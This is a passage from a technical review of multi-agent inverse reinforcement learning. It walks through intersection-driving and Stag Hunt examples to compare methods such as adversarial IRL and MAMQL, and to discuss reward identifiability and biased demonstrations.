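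Suppose the recordings include 1,000 cars at the line, each with a 20% risk of collision if it went. Of these, 183 went and 817 waited five steps. If $\beta = 2$, going was worth $\frac{1}{2}\ln(817/183) \approx 0.75$ less than waiting. With an arrival reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, waiting was worth about 1.55, so going was worth about 0.80. A car that goes arrives 80% of the time, which is worth 1.6. The risk of collision must therefore subtract about 0.8 on average, which implies a collision penalty of about $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

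So the algorithm can recover the −4 even though nobody specified that collisions were bad and 183 drivers took a risk that wasn't worth taking. But it needs the right $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the same counts would give a penalty of about 7.7.

### Modelling how the agents respond to one another

In that example, the 20% risk was given. At a real junction, it comes from the other drivers' choices. The simplest approach is to treat their behavior as fixed, like the timing of a traffic light. Suppose the recorded drivers brake whenever somebody creeps over the line. An algorithm that treats this braking as fixed will estimate that creeping is safe, and it may infer that drivers who creep have almost no dislike of collisions. If four cars then train together on the inferred rewards, those rewards give none of them much reason to brake for the others.

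Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, measured how much performance suffers when the inference method treats the opponent as a passive part of the environment. In their game, two players share a four-by-five grid, and the ball may change hands when both land on the same square. They inferred the rewards once with a single-agent method, which makes this simplification, and once with a multi-agent method, which assumes that each player guards against the other's best play. They then had a player using the first set of rewards play against one using the second.

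The player with the multi-agent rewards won between 62% and 100% of the games that had a winner, although the two players should have been evenly matched. The percentage depended on the rules for losing the ball and on the algorithms' prior assumptions about the rewards. In six of the nine comparisons, that player won every game that had a winner.

Lin and colleagues suggest that single-agent methods struggle partly because good players randomise their play. A soccer player who always runs left is easy to block, so good players mix their moves. Against an opponent with fixed habits, mixing is no better than always playing the best move, and a single-agent method has difficulty accounting for it. The test was favourable to the multi-agent method, since one player's gain was always the other's loss and both algorithms received the players' complete policies, which few engineers will have.

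Treating the other agents as decision-makers requires some notion of equilibrium. Yu and colleagues object to the Nash equilibrium because it assumes that nobody takes a suboptimal action. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every agent is instead noisily rational, given how the others choose. For the two cars in the payoff table near the beginning, if both waiting is worth 1 to each and $\beta = 1$, each car goes with a probability of about 28%, and about 8% of encounters end in a collision.

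Yu and colleagues found this equilibrium hard to fit to data, because it is defined only by conditions that the policies must meet, with no formula for the joint behaviour. They defined another, the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*, in which the agents take turns revising their actions. Each makes a noisily rational choice given what the others are currently doing. The equilibrium is the set of frequencies that the possible combinations of actions settle into after many rounds. With the same rewards and the same $\beta$, a car that sees the other going will go too only 0.3% of the time, so only about 0.13% of encounters end in a collision.

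The choice between these models can change the inferred reward completely. Suppose the real drivers decide at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, and crash in 8% of encounters. An algorithm that assumes the turn-taking model will infer that each driver saw the other coming and went anyway 28% of the time. Even with the correct values for every other outcome, it would infer that a collision is worth about +0.9. An agent trained on this reward would have little incentive to avoid collisions, although the drivers wanted to avoid them.

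### The adversarial method of 2019

Yu and colleagues describe multi-agent adversarial IRL as the first method to fit noisily rational agents in large games with unknown dynamics. Researchers now use it mostly as a baseline, but newer methods are easier to understand as reactions to it.

The method assumes that the demonstrators' policies form the turn-taking equilibrium for some unknown set of rewards, and it searches for the rewards that make the recorded actions most probable. There is no formula for the probability of a combination of actions, so Yu and colleagues use a product of simpler probabilities, one for each agent's action given the others' actions. They prove that with enough demonstrations this product leads to the same rewards.

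Another obstacle remains. To find out how probable a reward makes a recorded crossing, an algorithm would have to weigh that crossing against every other possible one. The adversarial method avoids this by training two networks for each agent. One is a policy that produces new crossings. The other, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that an action came from the recordings rather than from the policy:

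$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + q(a_i \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is the combination of all the agents' actions, $q(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$'s policy picks action $a_i$, and $f$ is the function the discriminator learns.

Suppose a car's policy brakes in some state with probability 0.2, and the discriminator has learned a value of 0.6 for $e^f$. Then $D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$, so braking in this state looks more like the recordings than like the policy. The policy trains on the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which equals $f - \ln q$ and is about 1.10 here, so it learns to brake more often. Once it brakes with probability 0.6, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.

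Training alternates between the two networks. The current policies produce a batch of crossings, the discriminators train to distinguish these from the recorded ones, and the policies then train on the new reward signals. This repeats until the policies settle. Yu and colleagues initialised the policies with behaviour cloning so they did not have to learn from scratch.

At the end of successful training, $f$ measures how much better an action is than the demonstrator's average in that state. This isn't yet a reward, because it includes everything the action leads to later. Yu and colleagues therefore build $f$ from two learned functions:

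$$f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the same form as potential-based shaping. They can account for the value of reaching a better state, leaving $g$ as the estimate of the reward.

Yu and colleagues tested this on three simulated games in which particles move around landmarks. Expert agents, trained on the true rewards, supplied 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one game, three agents had to cooperate to reach three landmarks. Agents trained by adversarial IRL got a return of −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for agents that moved at random. In a competitive game, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to keep it away. The trained agent did as well as the expert when each faced an expert adversary.

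The rewards themselves matched less closely. In the competitive game, the inferred rewards had an average linear correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, so they accounted for about half of the variation. The average rank correlation, which measures only whether two rewards rank behaviour in the same order, was 0.72, but for one of the two players it was 0.53. So agents can behave almost exactly like the demonstrators even when the inferred rewards only roughly resemble the true ones. This may not matter to somebody who only needs copies of the experts, but it is a bigger problem for anybody who wants to reuse the rewards in a new setting, which is one of the main reasons for inferring them.

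### Averaging over the other agents

Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL), a newer method from Haynam and colleagues, doesn't use a discriminator. It learns one value function for each agent, averaged over the other agents' likely actions. For example, if car B goes with probability 0.2, going is worth $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ to car A. With four cars and three actions each, a full value function needs 81 entries for each state, while the averaged one needs 3.

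Once the method has these averages, the noisily rational choice rule turns them into a policy, so there is no separate policy to train against a discriminator. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which let Haynam and colleagues borrow the training rule of IQ-Learn, a single-agent method. Each update raises the rewards that the value function implies for the demonstrated actions and lowers the values that the agents' current behaviour reaches. Haynam and colleagues used a version in which raising an implied reward above 2 brings no further benefit, which prevents the rewards from growing without limit.

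The reward comes out by subtraction. The value of an action consists of its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, so

$$\bar{R}(s,a_i) = \bar{Q}(s,a_i) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where the bars mark averages over the other agents' actions. Suppose a car is two steps from the far side, the arrival reward is 2 and the discount factor is 0.95. Moving forward is worth 1.9 and leads to a state worth 2. The immediate reward is therefore $1.9 - 0.95 \times 2 = 0$. On the last step, moving forward is worth 2 and nothing follows, so the reward is 2. (The method's own definition of $V$ also includes a term for the randomness of the policy, which this example leaves out.)

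The inferred reward is still an average, but a designer would want to know the penalty for a collision. Haynam and colleagues train a second network to assign a reward to each combination of actions, so that these rewards average to the inferred value. Several assignments give the same average. Car A's average of 0.8 fits rewards of −4 for a collision and 2 for a free crossing, but it also fits −8 and 3. A regularisation term must determine which assignment the network learns.

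Calculating the expected value of the next state at the intersection would mean considering all 27 combinations of the other three cars' actions, so Haynam and colleagues use only the next state that occurred in the recording. They acknowledge that this biases the estimate, but argue that the bias should shrink as the learned policies become more like the experts'.

### How well MAMQL did

The three test environments mix cooperation and competition to different degrees. In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same moment. In Overcooked, two cooks each receive 10 whenever either delivers a soup. The third is a four-car intersection with the same rewards as the running example. Haynam and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 test runs.

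| | Gems, each agent | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, given all agents' actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

At the intersection, MAMQL nearly matched the experts. In Overcooked it reached only 54% of their return, though the methods that handled each agent separately almost never delivered a soup. The version of IQ-Learn that handles each agent separately repeats the mistake from the soccer game, and it did worse than MAMQL in every environment. In Gems, the version of IQ-Learn that received everyone's actions learned to go only for purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up their own gems on the way.

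It is less clear how well the experts drove. Haynam and colleagues' formula for the return sums all agents' rewards, but the table's title and the text describe the figures as averages. If 1.72 is an average per car, the maximum is 2, and about 4% of cars crashed if collisions explain the whole shortfall. If it is a total for four cars, the maximum is 8, and the experts must have crashed in a large share of their crossings. The Overcooked figures fit a total better, because a soup takes almost the whole 50-step run and an average of 24.3 per cook would require more than two soups. On either reading, MAMQL drove like its demonstrators.

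MAMQL also learned quickly, needing about 13,000 episodes of practice in Gems, 4,000 in Overcooked and 10,000 at the intersection. The version of IQ-Learn with all agents' actions needed between 31,000 and 45,000. Haynam and colleagues list 100,000 for adversarial IRL in all three environments, but this is probably not a measurement, since it is a round number that matches one they quote from earlier work on similar tasks. The amount of recorded data is also uncertain, because the paper reports sizes of up to 70,000 as steps in one place and episodes in another.

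Adversarial IRL did worse than behaviour cloning at the intersection, which is surprising because in 2019 it had come close to the experts in every game. Haynam and colleagues say that they tuned the available settings thoroughly, but adversarial training is delicate, and researchers seldom get the best results from baselines that compete with their own method. The comparison between MAMQL and the two versions of IQ-Learn is more informative, because all three share the same training rule.

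Haynam and colleagues used reinforcement learning agents as demonstrators instead of people. They trained the experts for Gems and the intersection and took an existing agent for Overcooked. Such experts probably fit the noisily rational model better than people would, and Haynam and colleagues warn that human biases may not fit it. The experts had also learned from handwritten rewards, so designers had done all the work of writing a reward before the inference began. In Gems, the written reward wasn't enough, and Haynam and colleagues added shaping to draw the experts towards the purple gems. The experiments show that MAMQL can recover much of an existing reward, but a designer who already has a reward doesn't need to infer one.

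### Inferred and written rewards side by side

Yin and colleagues compare the two approaches directly on task allocation, with five, ten or twenty vehicles dividing 20, 40 or 60 tasks on a square map. The hand-written reward gives 7.5 for completing a task and subtracts penalties of 0.5 for time and 1.5 for energy. They trained two standard algorithms, MAPPO and MASAC, on this reward. They trained their own system on a reward that it adjusted by comparing the vehicles' routes with expert routes.

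| Ten vehicles, 60 tasks | Return | Steps needed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted reward | 196.9 | 89.9 | 746 |
| Written reward, MAPPO | 169.5 | 104.4 | 971 |
| Written reward, MASAC | 144.6 | 117.8 | 945 |

The adjusted reward also gave the highest return in the other eight combinations of vehicles and tasks. Its advantage in time was smallest with 20 vehicles and 60 tasks, where it needed 67.0 steps and MAPPO needed 67.9. When Yin and colleagues removed the inference but kept the networks that analyse routes and tasks, performance fell further than when they removed either of those networks.

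This result is weaker evidence for inference than it first appears, because the inferred reward is $\alpha r + \beta$, where $r$ is the written reward and a network chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (here $\beta$ is an added constant, not the precision). According to the pseudocode, the adjustment applies only when a vehicle finishes a task. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the reward for completing a task rises from 7.5 to 10. A designer could have made that change by editing one number, although the network can keep changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ during training. Yin and colleagues did not compare against a written reward with retuned weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain required demonstrations.

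Yin and colleagues calculated every return in the table with the original written reward. No agent could outscore one that had learned to maximise that reward perfectly, so the adjusted reward must have led to higher returns by making learning easier, much as shaping does. The shorter distances and times do support their claim that the adjusted reward serves the operator better, but the demonstrations came from an optimisation algorithm, again not from people, and it solved the task with everything standing still.

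Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, compare inferred rewards with the true ones. Their learner takes part in the task rather than watching from outside, and has to work out what the expert wants while the expert reacts to it, like a car learning what a pedestrian is about to do. The method runs two nested loops. The inner loop fits the expert's reward to the latest encounters, and the outer loop changes the learner's behaviour to increase its reward, which leads to new encounters.

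Mao and colleagues ran four simulations and also tested an ordinary IRL method that ignores how the learner affects the expert. The figures below are the learner's returns.

| | True rewards | Interactive IRL | IRL that ignores mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 5.03 | 4.84 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft, two allied units | 19.01 | 18.87 | 17.56 |
| Robot and human navigating | −20.22 | −21.09 | −101.45 |
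| Security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −20.13 |

Interactive IRL came within about 5% of the true rewards throughout. Ignoring the mutual influence severely hurt the robot's performance and did less harm elsewhere. Oddly, ignoring it in the deception game gave the learner a much higher return. The opponent's return there was lower than it should have been, so the learner had probably practised against a weak imitation of the real opponent.

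In these simulations, the true reward stands in for a hand-written reward without mistakes, and the inferred reward performed almost as well. Booth and colleagues' study showed that real hand-written rewards are often worse than the true reward. A more useful comparison would give a designer and an IRL algorithm the same task and amount of time, and score both on an outcome that neither trained on.

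### What each agent can see

MAMQL and the adversarial method both use a Markov game in which every agent knows the full state. The experimenter may know the full state from an overhead camera or a simulator, but the agents often don't. In Sengadu Suresh and colleagues' onion-sorting example, the state includes whether the human sorter has already noticed a blemish, because that determines what she will do next. A robot across the table can inspect the onion but can't tell what she has noticed. If its policy depends on this information, the robot has to guess, and it and the human may reach for the same onion.

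The same thing can happen at the intersection. A recording from above shows the cyclist behind the van, and it shows the driver who could see him braking. An algorithm that gives every car the full state will learn policies that brake for cyclists the car can't see, and no car on the road will be able to carry them out.

Sengadu Suresh and colleagues changed the adversarial method so that each policy depends only on what its agent observes. The discriminator and the network that estimates values still get full information, since they are only needed during training. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to feed a patient who moved towards the spoon, with a penalty for touching the patient anywhere but the mouth. When the robot could not observe the patient's pose perfectly, the policies from multi-agent adversarial IRL and from another method that assumes the full state is observable got close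 to the mouth but missed it and dropped some of the food. The new method's policy took a slightly longer path than the expert but fed the patient without harmful contact.

To achieve this, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues had to make a stronger assumption about goals. Their method infers a single reward for the whole team, which suits two people sorting onions but not four cars competing for a crossing.

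## What demonstrations leave undetermined

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, agents played almost exactly like the experts even though the inferred rewards only roughly resembled the true ones. Better data would not have closed the whole gap, because many reward functions would explain even unlimited recordings of perfect choices equally well. These functions form the *feasible reward set*. The set is much larger with several agents than with one, and some of the functions in it describe a different game.

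### A single perfect driver

Suppose first that only one driver is making decisions and always takes the best action. Doubling the rewards, from 2 and −4 to 4 and −8, doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy either. An observer who sees only the driver's actions can't tell these rewards apart.

Perfect choices also do not reveal how strongly the driver prefers one action to another. Suppose that arriving is worth 2, the discount factor is 0.95, and the driver can either go now or wait safely for five steps. In the recordings, the driver always goes when the risk of a collision is 1% and always waits when it is 20%. Waiting at 20% implies a collision penalty above about 0.26, and going at 1% implies one below about 43. More recordings at the same two risk levels would not narrow this range. Penalties of 4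 and 40 both fit, but at a junction where the risk is 5%, a car trained with a penalty of 4 would go and a car trained with 40 would wait.

According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. The paper proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss instead. At the 5% junction, going could lose up to 1.81 in expected return, if the true penalty is 43, while waiting could lose at most 0.34, if it is 0.26, so waiting is the safer choice. An engineer can also use the worst-case loss to judge whether the recordings are good enough for the intended use. If the loss is too large, the engineer needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

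### Known noise and additional experts

Drivers who make occasional mistakes reveal more than perfect ones. If the observer knows their precision $\beta$, the choice rule turns the frequencies of their actions into differences in value, which also fixes the scale of the rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that describes what is still missing. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, exactly one reward fits the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v$ the value of each state:

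$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The terms with $v$ amount to potential-based shaping, so noise removes the other ambiguities but leaves this one. In a problem with 1,000 states and three actions, the reward consists of 3,000 numbers, and the observer can still choose 1,000 numbers freely.

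A second expert with the same reward but different circumstances can remove this freedom. For example, drivers might have the same goals in dry and wet weather, but their cars take longer to stop in the wet. Each expert's demonstrations leave their own $v$ open, but both must lead to the same reward. Cao and colleagues gave a condition under which this determines the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues turned it into one that is easy to check. They build a matrix from the two experts' transition probabilities and discount factors, with a row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. The experts can even act in the same environment and differ only in how heavily they discount the future.

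Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a driver who receives an extra reward of 5 whenever it rains will drive exactly like one who doesn't. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since a bonus for rain never affects which action is best. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two experts produces the best policy in a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward.

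### One equilibrium of the Stag Hunt

With several agents, the missing information can affect behaviour much more. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible set as all rewards under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. An earlier version of their paper illustrates the problem with the Stag Hunt, where two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. In its example, each hunter gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and 0 if they choose differently. (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both equilibria, since a hunter who switched alone would get 0.

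Suppose the hunters always choose (Stag, Stag). If this is an equilibrium, neither can gain by switching alone:

$$R^1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge R^1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}), \qquad R^2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge R^2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare})$$

The game has eight payoffs, and the recordings constrain them only through these two comparisons. They reveal nothing about what happens when both choose Hare, or what a hunter gets for choosing Stag alone. Freihaut and Ramponi give two alternative tables that also fit. In this one, hunter 1's payoff comes first:

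| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Stag is now dominant, meaning that it gives a higher reward whatever the other hunter does. An agent that chooses Stag gets 2 instead of 0 if the other chooses Stag, and 0 instead of −1 if the other chooses Hare. (Hare, Hare) is therefore no longer an equilibrium. An agent trained on this table would keep choosing Stag even with a partner who always chooses Hare. In the true game, it would get 0, while choosing Hare would have given it 1.

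The other table has equilibria that the true game lacks:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

If one hunter chooses Stag, the other gets 2 for either choice. If one chooses Hare, the other gets −1 for Stag and −10 for Hare. So (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) are equilibria, as is (Stag, Stag). Agents trained on this table could settle on hunting different animals, and both would get nothing in the true game.

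These new equilibria depend on a tie. Assuming that each hunter strictly preferred Stag when the other chose Stag would rule out this table. The formal definition in the earlier version requires a strict preference, but the 2025 conference version allows ties. Even without ties, the payoff for (Hare, Hare) could be anything. If it were 100 for each hunter, agents trained on the inferred rewards would do best by both choosing Hare, but would earn 1 each in the true game instead of 3.

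Mistakes like this can grow when the game continues. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which the players' first choices send them to one of three states, where they remain forever. An algorithm may choose a reward from the exact feasible set and train agents to an equilibrium of that reward, yet an agent could still gain on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the original game by changing its strategy alone. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 1 at every step adds up to 20.

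The missing information grows quickly with the number of agents. If the four cars at the intersection made a single simultaneous choice between three actions, each car's reward would consist of 81 numbers, or 324 for all four. Observing one equilibrium in which no car randomises gives only eight comparisons, two for each car. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest a stricter definition, under which a feasible reward must support every equilibrium of the original game. But people who share a junction have usually settled on one convention, so recordings of them won't show the other equilibria, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, requires only that the reward make the demonstrated actions relatively more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do.

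### What noisy choice reveals

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use the quantal response equilibrium, in which both hunters sometimes choose Hare, so the recordings contain all four combinations of choices. But a hunter who can't see their partner's choice in advance responds only to how often the partner makes each choice. So, as with MAMQL, the recordings determine only each action's reward averaged over the partner's choices.

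In their numerical example, hunter 1 chooses Stag 78% of the time with a precision of 0.5, and hunter 2 chooses it 89% of the time with a precision of 1. The payoffs are symmetric. Let $A$ be a hunter's payoff when both choose Stag and $D$ when both choose Hare. A hunter who chooses Hare alone gets $B$, and one who chooses Stag alone gets $C$. For each hunter, the choice rule gives the average advantage of Hare over Stag:

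$$0.89(B-A) + 0.11(D-C) = \frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.22}{0.78} \approx -2.53$$

$$0.78(B-A) + 0.22(D-C) = \ln\frac{0.11}{0.89} \approx -2.09$$

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $B-A \approx -2.97$, and then $D-C \approx 1.03$. The true differences are −3 and 1, and the errors come from rounding the percentages. Freihaut and Ramponi use slightly different right-hand sides, −2.58 and −2.14, which give −3.02 and 0.98. Their February 2025 version prints the first difference as 3, without the minus sign. This must be a slip, since +3 would make $D-C$ about −48. The main text of the 2025 conference version no longer includes the example.

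The earlier version also describes 0.5 and 1 as values of $\lambda$. Elsewhere in the paper, $\lambda$ multiplies the entropy, so it is the inverse of the precision. If 0.5 were an inverse precision here too, the same percentages would give $B-A \approx 0.83$ and $D-C \approx -12.4$. Getting one hunter's noise level wrong by a factor of four would therefore turn a coordination game into one in which each hunter wants to do the opposite of the other.

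Even with the right precisions, the equations determine only two payoff differences, not the four payoffs, and they do so only because the payoffs are symmetric and the hunters differ in precision. Without symmetry, there are four unknown differences and still two equations, so the table in which Stag is dominant becomes possible again. Multiplying hunter 1's payoffs in that table by 1.34 and hunter 2's by 1.17 makes the hunters choose Stag 78% and 89% of the time, exactly as observed. Freihaut and Ramponi say that noisy choice rules out rewards like those in their two tables, but in this example it does so only if the observer already knows that the payoffs are symmetric.

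In later experiments with simple games, rewards inferred from noisy equilibria did not create new equilibria in which every player acts without randomising. They also correlated much better with the true rewards than rewards inferred from Nash equilibria did. Freihaut and Ramponi, who ran the experiments, attribute this partly to noisy players trying a wider range of actions, and partly to noise leaving the game with a single equilibrium.

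The claim of a single equilibrium doesn't hold at every noise level. If both hunters have a precision of 5, the original Stag Hunt has three quantal response equilibria, in which each hunter chooses Stag about 1%, 17% or almost 100% of the time. In the third, a hunter chooses Hare about once in 3.3 million rounds. Recordings of more skilled demonstrators therefore contain less information about what they are avoiding.

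### How many observations are enough

With finite data, the policies and the transition probabilities are themselves estimates. Freihaut and Ramponi assume a simulator that can produce samples from any state and any combination of actions. For two noisily rational agents, they prove that a number of samples of the following order is enough, leaving aside logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}$$

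$|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of actions of the two agents, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits how much an agent could gain by switching from the policy it learned from the inferred reward. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that either demonstrator assigns to any action.

With more agents, $|A||B|$ becomes the product of all the agents' action counts, which is 81 for four cars with three actions each and 59,049 for ten. Other parts of the bound can matter even more. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 680, and halving the probability of the rarest action multiplies it by 16.

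The formula is an upper bound for a method that samples every combination equally often, so a better method might need far less data. Freihaut and Ramponi also point out that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents. Agents that train on written rewards can also face this growth.

Rare actions can mislead an observer even when the demonstrators make no mistakes. In an exact equilibrium, a player who randomises must be indifferent between all the actions it uses. If the recordings miss one of those actions, the observer will wrongly conclude that it may be worse than the rest. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed may be infinite unless there is a known lower limit on the probability of each action used. For example, it takes about 30,000 observations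 to have a 95% chance of seeing an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at least once.

### Learning from different partners

In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu and colleagues split the problem into one single-agent problem per player, which lets them handle larger games. The rewards they inferred with a naive method failed with new players, and the Stag Hunt suggests why. If hunter 2 always chooses Stag, the recordings contain no information about how hunter 1 values the two actions when its partner chooses Hare, which is the situation the agent faces when a new partner does so. Fu and colleagues also identify conditions under which the rewards can be recovered exactly in one-shot games, Markov games and auctions, and report that such rewards carry over to new settings.

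Recording an agent with different partners can supply some of what is missing. Suppose hunter 1 also plays with someone who chooses Stag only half the time, and now chooses Stag 62% of the time. This gives another equation about the same hunter:

$$0.5(B-A) + 0.5(D-C) = \frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.38}{0.62} \approx -0.98$$

Together with hunter 1's earlier equation, it gives differences of about −3 and 1 without assuming that the payoffs are symmetric.

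Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, turn this idea into a method for two-player games. A leader commits to a policy, and a noisily rational follower with unknown rewards responds. They prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy can leave the leader with a loss that no amount of data removes. Their algorithm instead keeps choosing leader policies that make the follower's responses as informative as possible. After a warm-up phase, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions.

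In tests on a simulated wildlife reserve, where a ranger patrol has to work out what poachers want, the algorithm matched or beat all five alternatives, including methods that received samples from a known equilibrium. But the poachers were simulated to fit the noisily rational model, and the algorithm was given their precision and the features their rewards depended on. It also handles only one-shot games so far. An engineer with only old recordings of a junction can't test how the drivers would respond to a new policy.

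Observing an agent with different partners can also show whether it cares about them. A driver who brakes for another car might dislike collisions or might want to help the other driver, and behavior with only one partner may fit both explanations. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others. They find that placing the agents in varied groups makes it possible to reliably tell the two motives apart.

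The averaging problem disappears if agents can see what their partners do before responding. An and Du (2026) prove in *DIML* that the choices of such agents reveal the difference in payoff between any two actions for each combination of the other agents' actions. The proof requires that the precision is known and that each combination occurs in the data. They recovered these differences accurately in simulations with up to 300 agents, but when their method assumed the wrong settings for how the agents learned, its predictions of behaviour under new conditions were very inaccurate.

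Even then, the hunters' choices show what each should do but not how much they help or harm each other. Suppose each hunter gets an extra 10 whenever the other chooses Hare. Neither can influence their own bonus in a one-shot game, so both respond as before. Yet (Hare, Hare) is now worth 11 to each of them and (Stag, Stag) only 3. An operator who wants to maximise the group's total has to find out about these effects some other way.

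### Restricting the form of the reward

Another way to make the rewards identifiable is to assume more about their form. Freihaut and Ramponi consider *linearly separable* rewards, which are the sum of one term for the agent's own action and another for its partner's action. Recordings from two environments that satisfy a rank condition are enough to recover such rewards up to a constant. But under a separable reward, the difference in immediate reward between two of an agent's actions is the same whatever its partner does. At the intersection, going instead of waiting changes a car's immediate reward by −4 if the other car also goes, and by +2 if the other car waits. A separable reward therefore cannot represent a collision between two cars, which is the main thing the designer wants to prevent.

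A weighted sum of known features is less restrictive, because a feature can depend on everyone's actions. The observer only has to recover a few weights instead of a number for every combination. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions under which noisy choices determine these weights, and its method returns a set of feasible weights when the conditions fail. Bergerault and colleagues explain that if an agent has n actions, its choices in a one-shot game with a fixed partner can determine at most n − 1 weights. If a car has three actions, its choices in one such game could determine the weights for arriving and colliding, but not a third weight for hard braking. Recordings from other states or with other partners could add the equations needed to determine the third weight.

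These results assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' precision. An observer who doesn't know it can't separate it from the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving the precision leaves every choice probability the same. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the two together by fixing the overall size of the weights at 1, which works if the features satisfy a rank condition and the agents don't choose completely at random. Because that size is a convention, the estimates show how bad a collision is relative to an arrival, but not the absolute scale of either. An engineer who later adds a written penalty of 10 for hard braking would not know whether that is large or small.

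Someone also has to choose the features used in the reward. If the drivers care about near misses but the features include only arrivals and collisions, the algorithm can account for their caution only through the collision weight. That weight may be too large at a junction where near misses are common and too small to explain the drivers' caution at another, even though every driver chose perfectly.

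## How flawed demonstrations distort the inferred reward, and what corrects for it

Real drivers also misjudge gaps, act out of habit and get in each other's way. If the model of how they choose actions leaves out a mistake, that mistake distorts the inferred reward. For example, the inferred penalty for collisions will be too large if drivers overestimate the risk of one, and too small if they underestimate it.

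In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bergerson (2021) reviewed how methods for several agents handle imperfect people. The review distinguishes random noise from biases and mental shortcuts, which consistently push a person's choices in the same direction. In a simulated soccer match, for example, rain or fatigue adds noise, while a player who always takes the first decent option that comes to mind, or prefers whatever is closest, makes the same kind of mistake in every match. More recordings help with noise if the algorithm accounts for it, but they don't correct a bias because the new recordings contain it too.

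### False beliefs about risk

In the running example, a driver who faces a five-step wait should be indifferent between going and waiting when the risk of a collision is about 7.5%. Suppose a hedge hides the side road, and drivers believe the risk is 7.5% when it is really 1%. They are indifferent, so about half of them go. An algorithm that assumes they know the true risk has to find a penalty $\hat c$ at which a 1% risk of losing $2+\hat c$ costs as much as the wait:

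$$0.01\,(2+\hat c) = 0.452, \qquad \hat c \approx 43$$

The true penalty is 4. On a road where cars approach faster than they seem to, the mistake might go the other way, with drivers again believing 7.5% when the risk is really 20%. The same calculation then gives a penalty of about 0.26. In general, if the arrival reward is $r$, the true penalty is $c$, and indifferent drivers believe the risk is $b$ when it is $p$, the algorithm infers

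$$\hat c = (r+c)\,\frac{b}{p} - r$$

| True risk when drivers believe 7.5% | Inferred collision penalty |
|---|---|
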